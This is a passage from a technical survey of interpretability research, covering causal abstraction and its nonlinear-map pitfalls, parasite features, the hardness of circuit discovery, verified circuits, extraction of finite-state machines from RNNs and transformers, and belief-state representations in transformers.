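DAS looks for abstraction maps only among rotations of the activations, on the assumption that a network stores each variable along a few straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed it and allowed any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, as long as five assumptions hold:

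- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all strings of text can.
- Each layer has a different activation for every input.
- At each layer, every possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for most practical cases, though they know of settings where the second or third fails. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if one ignores numerical rounding.

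In the proof, the map does the algorithm's computation. If each input produces a different activation, a complex enough map can identify the input from the activation and work out the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The perfect score then reflects the complexity of the map. Philosophers have similarly claimed that any physical object implements any automaton if the mapping is free enough.

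Proving that such maps exist doesn't show that they can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. They began with a small network and Geiger and colleagues' task of matching pairs of items. With linear maps, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which looked like evidence about where the network stores its comparisons. With a complex nonlinear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

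The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet the algorithm fitted models of every size with an IIA of 100% when their weights were still random.

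Allowing only linear maps is the obvious remedy, and the results partly support it. As the 410-million-weight model trained, its scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task, while the most complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. But Sutter and colleagues could not turn this into a principled argument for linear maps. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. There is also strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these.

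The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in their training. If a map had captured how the model keeps track of the giver, changing the names should have made little difference.

Researchers had a similar argument about probes some years earlier. A powerful probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the layer, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

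### Parasite features

A linear map can also pass the test even if the network does not use the variable that the swap appears to reveal. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a layer has one direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that controls the output. A map can pass by linking the two.

The paper illustrates this with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a feminine subject takes a plural verb. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the hypothesis can pass. The coordinate g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and later layers ignore it. The coordinate n is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and later layers produce "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. A linear map takes c = g + n/2 as the variable in the hypothesis and keeps g as the leftover coordinate.

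1. The base sentence is about a man, so g = −1, n = −1 and c = −1.5.
2. The source sentence is about a woman, so g = 1, n = −1 and c = 0.5.
3. The swap gives the base sentence the source's c of 0.5 and leaves its g at −1.
4. Converting back gives n = 2(c − g) = 2(0.5 + 1) = 3.

Because n is now positive, the network produces "are", as the hypothesis predicts. The map has turned a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number, although the network never connects the two. A rotation could not do this here, because it could raise n by at most 1, not enough to make it positive. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

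They then looked for parasite features in trained models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the billion-weight version of Pythia, they found a map through which the subject's gender strongly influenced whether the verb was singular or plural. The map also worked on sentences held back from training, so new inputs of the same kind did not expose the problem.

No researcher would seriously propose that a model chooses verbs this way. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it may well have a variable for carrying the one. If it does, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The more flexible map appeared to find one, and swapping its values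 changed the answers as predicted.

Sutter and colleagues checked this result in several ways, including removing the two directions in the model's activations that the map used. Accuracy on the additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random directions. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on these directions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

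They also moved activations to many points in the plane formed by the two directions and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. But when they repeated the procedure for a variable the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In a further test, they linked the difference between carrying and not carrying to changes in the answer other than 10, which would make no sense for a real carry. The model may still have a carry variable in some other form, but the successful swaps are not evidence of one.

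### Changes of coordinates that do no harm

Two descriptions can differ without contradicting each other. A concept may occupy a whole block of coordinates, and two networks may arrange the same information differently within that block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes of this kind preserve causal meaning, starting from a correct abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block.

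Re-encoding each block separately, in any reversible way, preserves every abstraction built on the blocks. So does moving coordinates to new positions, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may leave others intact.

Suppose two coordinates x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1 and each represent one concept. Replacing them with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂ loses no information, but the first concept now depends on both new coordinates. The intervention "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy y₂ into y₁", so it no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value.

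This result reduces the problem of non-uniqueness, because descriptions that differ only within blocks have the same causal meaning. It would also rule out the map in the gender example, which mixes a block for gender with a block for number. But applying the rule requires knowing the correct blocks, and Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks and the abstraction are given.

Their only experiment used artificial data and small autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders' design matched how the data was generated. They trained ten autoencoders to receive interventions and kept the four that were accurate enough. Interventions designed for a separate reference autoencoder worked on all four, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012.

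### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what makes a circuit correct, they would still have to find one. A network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, so trying them all is impossible. Some problems with this many candidates can be solved without checking each one, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether circuit finding is among them. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers, and treats each neuron as a separate unit.

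A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP-hard problems have no such method unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. An NP-hard problem is also NP-complete if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. Some problems are harder still because even checking a solution is difficult, which can happen when a circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Counting solutions is usually at least as hard as finding one.

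| Question | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most k neurons reproduce the output on its own? | NP-complete | harder class (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activations of at most k neurons from another run produce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k neurons overlap with every working circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
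| How many working circuits are there? | counting version of NP-complete (#P-complete) | at least as hard (#P-hard) |
| Can any k neurons in a chosen group fail without changing the output? | hard in general, tractable for small groups | hard in general, tractable for small groups and few input neurons |
| What is one working circuit, with one neuron that it cannot do without? | tractable | open |
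| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | tractable | open |

The first four questions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always get within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, or get as close as desired in percentage terms by running for longer. They also ruled out three kinds of method that are only usually correct or only usually fast. The problems remain hard even for networks with few layers.

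The problem in the last row of the table is close to probing a single neuron, and it is easy. So recognising that a neuron responds to a pattern can take little computation, even when finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour is intractable.

The quasi-minimal circuit in the second-to-last row is more useful than it may look. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and removing at least one of its neurons would break it. The full network works and an empty one does not, so if a program removes neurons in a fixed order, the circuit must stop working at some point. The program can find such a point quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit can still contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

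This explains some of the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One well-known method tests each component of a network in turn and removes it if that makes little difference to the behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Accordingly, researchers often find that circuits from such tools contain unnecessary parts, vary with the analysis settings, or stop matching the network on inputs outside the test set.

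These hardness results all concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient method can be expected to solve every instance, but trained networks could be among the easier instances. Programs that solve the best-known NP-complete problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas, often do well in practice, and any NP-complete question in the table can be translated into that problem for them to solve. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes these questions easier, but they think the failures of existing tools are evidence against this.

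### Circuits with guarantees

Another response is to aim for a weaker kind of circuit and prove that it works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Their method joins the network to a copy of the candidate circuit and gives both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in the region, whereas an ordinary test checks only a sample of inputs.

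A circuit's output also depends on how the rest of the network is set. Researchers commonly set the left-out components to zero or to their average values, and either choice can be misleading. Hadad and colleagues can instead certify that the circuit keeps working when the left-out components take any of the values they would have across a region of inputs.

They also distinguish four ways in which a circuit can be minimal. Their example is a network that outputs the XOR of six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂ and v₆ = 0. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂.

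| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails if it loses any one component, but still works if it loses both v₂ and v₃. Stronger guarantees require more tests. In a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of log n tests, while finding a locally minimal one takes up to about n². For a million components, that is about 20 tests versus as many as a trillion, and each test may require a slow run of the verifier.

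The example also shows that a circuit can be proven correct without being the only correct one. The circuit v₁ and the circuit v₂, v₄ share no components, yet both compute x₂ on every input, so a verifier could certify either.

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on image-processing networks that are standard in verification research and far smaller than a language model such as Kimi K3. Their circuits stayed faithful throughout the certified regions, while tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling. But the regions surround chosen inputs, so a certificate does not cover a hidden trigger outside them.

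## Can a finite-state machine be extracted from a trained network?

A circuit usually explains a single output, whereas a finite-state machine describes a whole sequence. The machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract such machines from networks trained on formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s, and the network learns to judge whether a string belongs to the set. When researchers choose the language, they know the correct machine in advance and can check the extracted machine against it.

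### Clustering the hidden states of recurrent networks

Early work used recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads one symbol at a time and carries a single list of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. The new hidden state depends only on the old one and the incoming symbol, so an RNN is already a state machine, but one with a practically unlimited number of states. Extracting a small machine requires grouping those states.

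*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) reviews the main ways to extract a finite-state machine from a trained network. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals, which split the space of hidden states into boxes, and treated each box as one state of the machine. Their program started in the box containing the initial hidden state, fed in each possible symbol, noted which boxes came next, and repeated this from each new box until it found no more. Other researchers used clustering algorithms such as k-means, which group recorded hidden states by closeness into a preset number of clusters.

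Both approaches group the hidden states before checking where they lead. Omlin and Giles's program took a box's transitions from a single hidden state inside it, so it would not detect another hidden state in the same box that led somewhere else. Grouping the six-value counter by size fails for the same reason. Smaller boxes help, but there are quickly too many of them. Even with only two intervals per hidden number, 8 hidden numbers give 256 boxes and 50 give about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method on networks with 50 or more hidden numbers, the program had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The machines it had built by then often had over 60,000 states, for languages that need at most ten.

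Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, started from the correct machine instead. They trained RNNs on about 500 random languages, whose smallest machines had up to 14 states, and trained probes to read the machine's state from the hidden state. The probes were not very accurate and did worse on larger machines, and nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. Accuracy rose when the researchers merged a few of the machine's states into "superstates", which suggests that the RNNs had learned a coarser version of the machine. But merging labels cannot lower a probe's accuracy, so part of the gain is automatic. In a merged machine, the current state and input symbol also may not determine the next state.

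### How L* builds a machine from queries

Weiss and colleagues instead based their approach on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. Finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, as Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. L* avoids this difficulty by choosing its own examples, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. It relies on a "teacher" that can answer two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a string is in the language. For an equivalence query, it says whether a proposed machine is right and, if it isn't, gives a string that the machine gets wrong, called a counterexample.

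Here is how L* learns parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s.

1. The program queries the empty string and its two one-symbol extensions, 0 and 1. The answers are no, no and yes.
2. The empty string is the first state. Since 0 got the same answer, the program assumes that it leads back to that state. The string 1 got a different answer, so it becomes a second state.
3. The program queries the extensions of the new state, 10 and 11. The answers are yes and no, which match the second and first states.
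4. Every state now has a next state for each symbol, so the program proposes a machine in which 0 changes nothing and 1 switches between the two states.
5. The teacher confirms that the machine is correct.

L* gets parity right on its first proposal and needs no counterexample. Suppose instead that the teacher is a network that was meant to learn parity but accepts only strings with exactly one 1. It gives the same five answers, so L* proposes the same two-state machine. The equivalence query should then return a counterexample such as 111, which the machine accepts and the network rejects. L* then adds a column to its table of answers, recording whether each string is accepted when a 1 is appended.

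| String so far | Accepted? | Accepted if a 1 follows? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | yes | A |
| 1 | yes | no | B |
| 11 | no | no | C |
| 0 | no | yes | A |
| 10 | yes | no | B |
| 110 | no | no | C |
| 111 | no | no | C |

The empty string and 11 have the same entry in the first column but different entries in the new one. The next proposal is correct and has three states, for no 1s, one 1 and more than one. L* therefore distinguishes states by what could come later, as computational mechanics does.

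### Checking a machine against a network

A network can easily answer membership queries, because it was trained to classify strings. Equivalence queries are harder. If two finite machines with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on one shorter than m + n, so a finite number of tests can show whether they are equivalent. This bound doesn't apply to a network with continuous hidden states, because it has no finite number of states. For example, an RNN might track parity by flipping the sign of a number, but shrink the number slightly with each flip. It would answer correctly until the number became too small to detect, perhaps after thousands of symbols.

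Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the equivalence query. Their program starts with all hidden states in one group, then explores the grouped network and the proposed machine side by side, trying short strings first. If the network and the machine classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. If one group corresponds to two different states of the machine, the program finds a continuation that should separate the two states and runs it through the network. The result shows either that the machine is wrong or that the group is too coarse. If the group is too coarse, the program splits it. Every counterexample the program finds is real, but the machine may still be wrong when it finds none.

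This worked very well on small languages. With a 30-second limit for each RNN, the program recovered exactly the right machine from 36 of 54 RNNs trained on random languages. Machines extracted from RNNs with up to 500 hidden numbers per layer agreed with those RNNs on about 99.9% of strings 1,000 symbols long.

Two harder languages show what the search for counterexamples adds. One consisted of strings of letters with balanced brackets, and the RNNs classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. With each counterexample, L* produced a machine that could handle brackets nested one level deeper, up to a depth of 8. With random testing instead, it reached only depth 2 or 3. Near the end, the program found an unbalanced string that one of the RNNs wrongly accepted. The other language was a simple format for email addresses. Within seconds, the program discovered that an RNN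 with no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings accepted "25.net". No small machine matched this RNN. The last machine L* proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. In a longer version of the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav treat such oversized machines as a sign that the network has not learned the intended rule.

### Transformers have no single state to group

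A transformer processes each token using vectors from all the earlier ones, rather than passing one hidden state from token to token, so researchers first have to decide what to count as its state.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained an RNN to imitate a BERT-type transformer and then ran L* on the RNN. BERT learned 11 of the 16 languages they tested, and for each of those 11 the extracted machine agreed with BERT on at least 95% of strings. The other results are harder to interpret. For example, recognising binary numbers divisible by 3 takes three states, one for each remainder, but BERT did no better than chance and the extracted machine had about 30 states. Zhang, Wei and Sun take this as evidence that BERT had memorised particular strings. However, the RNN agreed with BERT on only 65% of strings here, so much of the machine's complexity may have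 come from the RNN's errors in imitating BERT.

Adriaensen and Maene applied the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to transformers, without the RNN, taking the activation just before the output as the state. They trained three tiny transformers on each of seven simple languages, using strings of 32 symbols. Each transformer had one layer and activations 16 numbers wide. L* returned exactly the intended machine for 19 of the 21 transformers.

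That success is misleading for parity. L* returned the two-state parity machine for two of the three transformers, but on average the three transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time, no better than chance. L* accepted a machine that the networks did not implement because the approximate equivalence query used short strings, on which it found no disagreement.

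The method was more useful for explaining why some transformers failed. When Adriaensen and Maene trained only on strings that belonged to the language, the networks did badly on several languages. A machine that recognises the language "only 1s" needs a state that permanently rejects any string containing a 0. The extracted machines, which matched the networks' answers perfectly, lacked this state because no training string contained a 0.

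Even a machine that gives all the right answers may not describe how the transformer gets from one state to the next. Replacing an RNN's hidden state changes everything after it, but in these one-layer transformers the activation before the output affects only the current answer, and the network computes the next answer from the string again. So the machine summarises the network's behaviour but fails the intervention test that parity passed in the counter.

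### Transformers that write out each step

A transformer can gain something like a hidden state by writing its current state into the text, which it then reads as input. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied small models like GPT-2 that do this. The model received a list of moves and had to write down the state after each one. There were 60 possible moves and 60 possible states. In the easiest task, the moves were additions on a clock with 60 positions. In the hardest, they were the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the order of the moves affected the final state.

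The models learned all three tasks almost perfectly. They also handled lists combining moves that had appeared only in separate lists during training, which makes it unlikely that they relied on patterns in the moves alone. To find the components responsible, Zhang and colleagues copied in activations from runs with a different answer. By far the largest effects came from the first-layer MLP at the position of the current move and the MLPs in the last few layers at the position of the previous state.

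Each next state can be reached by 60 of the 3,600 combinations of a previous state and a move. Many neurons in the late layers were active mainly on combinations that led to one state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the last layer's neurons to states in this way, though only 15.5% matched a state's combinations exactly. They then used two measures to compare which neurons were active on different prompts.

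- Compression applies to two prompts that lead to the same state. It is the number of neurons active on both, divided by the number active on at least one.
- Distinction applies to two prompts that lead to different states. It is 1 minus the same fraction.

If two prompts each activate ten neurons and share nine of them, the fraction is 9/11, or 0.82. Both measures were close to 1 at every step, as we would expect if each state had its own set of neurons. But these neurons push the model towards the token it is about to write, and that token names the state. Any model that writes the right answer using separate neurons for each token would score well, however it arrived at the answer.

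Altering the written states gives better evidence of a transition law. Changing any state except the latest had almost no effect, but changing the latest cut the accuracy of the next state to 1.7%. A true state machine would also fail this way, because in these tasks the same move from different states always leads to different results. The evidence would be stronger if the model's wrong answers were the ones that follow from the altered state.

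Training on text with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Probes could then read the true previous state from the activations even when the written one was false. The extra training made the model more reliable but its state harder to locate, because the latest written state no longer determined what came next.

The machine also worked only up to a certain length. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of up to 20 moves, and it got 99% of lists of 20 completely right. Its accuracy fell to 53% at 23 moves, 9% at 25 and zero at 30, while an LSTM, a type of RNN, made no mistakes at any of these lengths. A finite-state machine would apply the same rule for combining a state with a move at every length, so one extracted from this transformer should come with the maximum length at which it describes the transformer.

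### Which state machines transformers learn

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies transformers that store numbers with fixed precision and receive no information about token positions. It proves that they can recognise a language exactly when the smallest finite-state machine for that language never returns to a state after leaving it. These transformers cannot recognise parity, because its machine switches back and forth between two states.

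Their experiments fitted the theory. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Every language within the limit had at least one run with perfect accuracy, and no language outside it did. On parity, the best of 15 transformers scored 52.1%, while LSTMs scored 100%. The limit may not apply to other designs. Li and Cotterell's transformers failed on brackets nested one or two deep. Adriaensen and Maene's handled these almost perfectly, but they had position information and were tested on strings of only 100 symbols.

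Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages and looked in the activations for the states of each language's machine. For the two languages whose machines never return to a state, a linear probe could separate all the states. The third language's machine does return to states, and its states were mixed together in the activations, so that even a nonlinear probe could not fully separate them. The best model for this language still predicted a permissible next symbol 98.3% of the time. A model can therefore predict very well even if its activations do not cleanly separate every state of the correct machine.

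*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends such tests to much longer inputs and to commercial models. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a list of updates to several variables and must give their final values, at four levels of difficulty. The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Some of the models were transformers, and others used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a fixed-size store like those in most of Kimi K3's layers.

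| Kind of update | Example | Transformers trained on the task | Gated DeltaNet trained on the task | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | learned, but failed on much longer lists | perfect at all lengths | strong |
| Overwrite with a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | learned, but failed on much longer lists | perfect at all lengths | strong |
| Change using the old value | x = x + 5 | learned, but failed on longer lists | perfect at all lengths | fell to chance on long inputs |
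| Swap two variables | x, y = y, x | not fully learned at training lengths | learned, but failed on much longer lists | fell to chance on long inputs |

The commercial models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. Their accuracy on the two harder levels fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. They did well on the easier levels, which came from the same lists but had simpler updates, so losing track of long texts does not fully explain the failure.

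In the harder levels, a change early in the list is more likely to affect the final answer, so a model cannot just look up the latest assignment. Samples of real Python code fell at both the easy and hard extremes, which suggests that hard state tracking matters in practice. On the easiest level, smaller open models could be nearly perfect in one format and close to chance when the same updates appeared as changes to a spreadsheet. A state machine extracted from a model's behaviour in one format may therefore not describe its behaviour in another.

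### How the number of states grows

The successful extractions all involve small machines. The machines that L* recovered exactly had about ten states or fewer, and the transformers it recovered them from had a single layer. Zhang and colleagues found 60 states in a larger model, but they were looking for states and a transition law they already knew. The languages were also artificial, with the current state and symbol determining the next state, whereas ordinary text may require probabilities over hidden states.

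Nested structure is a serious obstacle to scaling up. With one type of bracket, a machine only has to track how many brackets are open, so 21 states are enough to follow balanced strings up to a depth of 20. Code commonly uses three types, which must close in the right order. The machine then needs a separate state for every sequence of open brackets, or 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ᵈ states for depth d. That is 364 states at depth 5, 88,573 at depth 10 and more than 5 billion at depth 20.

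*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same growth for grammars in which phrases contain smaller phrases. If a grammar has N kinds of phrase and nests them d deep, a flat machine can need on the order of Nᵈ states, because each combination of unfinished phrases needs its own state. Variables cause similar growth without nesting. Five variables with ten possible values each have 100,000 combined states, but a causal model can represent them with five variables.

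A transformer does not have to store these combinations as separate states. Nandakumar and colleagues construct one that predicts which words can come next in such a grammar, and its number of layers grows only in proportion to the nesting depth. Each transformer layer combines small phrases into larger ones. The construction uses simplified attention and gets bigger as the number of possible sentence structures grows. It also doesn't show that training would find the same solution. Nandakumar and colleagues also cite experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on nested grammars with more than 10⁸⁰ possible strings. The models generated almost perfect strings, and linear probes could read the grammar's phrase types from their activations. For networks like these, a short list of phrase types and rules for combining them would be a far more practical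 high-level model than a flat list of states.

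## What if the network tracks probabilities rather than discrete states?

In the formal languages of the last section, the symbols read so far determine the machine's state. Many processes give only uncertain clues to their state. The standard description of such a process is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a fixed set of unobserved states, a probability for each transition between states, and a probability that each state emits each visible symbol.

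Suppose an HMM has two hidden states, A and B. At every step it emits a symbol, then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit "0". An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. The observer may be a person or a program, and "belief" is only a technical term here. One update goes like this:

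1. Before any symbol arrives, A and B each have probability 0.5.
2. The observer sees a "1". The chance of being in A and emitting "1" was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For B it was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
3. Dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.55 gives A a probability of 0.727.
4. The HMM may now switch, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

Let b be the row of current probabilities, one for each state, and let Tₓ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits symbol x and moves to state j. After x is observed, the new belief is bTₓ, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1.

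A second "1" raises the probability of A to 0.781, while a "0" lowers it to 0.404. The order of the symbols also matters, because recent symbols reveal more about the present state. The sequence "10" leads to 0.404, but "01" leads to 0.505. Longer sequences keep producing new values, so an observer that tracks this two-state process exactly needs an unlimited number of belief states.

Rounding the belief to "probably A" or "probably B" doesn't give a two-state machine. After "1111" the probability of A is 0.841, and after "01" it is 0.505, so both count as "probably A". If a "0" comes next, the first falls to 0.581 and keeps its label, while the second falls to 0.281 and becomes "probably B". Grouping the counter by size failed in the same way. The unrounded belief has an exact transition law, since the current belief and the next symbol determine the next belief. A correct high-level model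 of a network could therefore consist of a few continuous numbers and a rule for updating them.

### Why a good predictor needs beliefs

Computational mechanics groups histories by the futures they imply. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the resulting states are the unique smallest set that predicts as well as possible. In an HMM without redundant states, different beliefs about the hidden state imply different futures, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish them.

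A predictor has to keep different beliefs separate even when they agree about the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats the sequence 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees "10" also gives the next symbol even odds, but the symbol after that is a 1 with probability 0.75. A predictor that merged the two histories would predict the next symbol just as well, but the one after it less well.

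A recurrent network carries only its hidden state forward, and it is a theorem that the best possible predictor of this kind must hold beliefs in that state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so experiments are needed to find out whether it holds beliefs in its activations.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3, an HMM with three hidden states and three symbols. The transformer received only the symbols, not the hidden states. A belief about which state the HMM is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input, and these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

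They then looked for the beliefs with a linear fit, which computes each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. A fit made on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern became sharper as training went on. When the researchers assigned the correct beliefs to the wrong inputs and fitted those instead, every point landed at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method had not forced a fractal onto the data.

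A second process emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The fit failed on each layer alone, including the last, but worked on the activations of all the layers together. It showed that the network had kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next symbol. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

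These results show that the belief is present in a simple, linear form. A network can solve the XOR task without a linear representation of beliefs, as someone has shown by building such a transformer by hand. A linear fit does not show that later layers use the belief, or that the network obtains it by updating an earlier belief. Shai and colleagues say they did not test the updating.

A fit also needs to be compared with the same fit on an untrained network. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. A perfect observer has to infer both which process is running and what state it is in. A linear fit recovered these combined beliefs with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The untrained score is well above zero, probably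 because even random weights carry recent symbols into the activations, and the belief depends heavily on those symbols. Ray and colleagues also report that the pattern was cleanest when the initial weights were small.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact update has to happen one symbol at a time, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 work around this. Attention treats each earlier symbol as a separate piece of evidence, shrinks its effect by a constant factor for every step since it appeared, and adds up the results.

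The two-state HMM shows how good this approximation is. A "1" moves the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.682 at the next step, a shift of 0.182, and each further step multiplies the shift by 0.8. A "0" lowers the probability by 0.222, and this shift shrinks at the same rate.

| Symbols seen | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 01 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
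| 10 | 0.404 | 0.423 |
| 11 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 1111 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The last sum is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. In the transformers, the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the added-up version, not the correct beliefs. The MLP then bent this fractal into nearly the right shape. The match was closest when the symbols gave a moderate amount of information about the state.

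Piotrowski and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that a layer needs two attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism) for some versions of Mess3. In these versions the hidden state tends to change at every step, so the evidence from a symbol should alternate between counting for and against a given state as the symbol gets older. One head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did worse on these versions, and those with two learned the predicted solution.

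A one-layer transformer therefore recomputes its belief at each position from the symbols. The update rule could predict its beliefs perfectly, but replacing the belief at one position would not affect the next, because attention has already read the earlier symbols. The machines extracted from one-layer transformers failed the intervention test for the same reason. Deeper transformers could pass beliefs from one position to another, but these experiments do not show whether they do.

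### Tracking several beliefs at once

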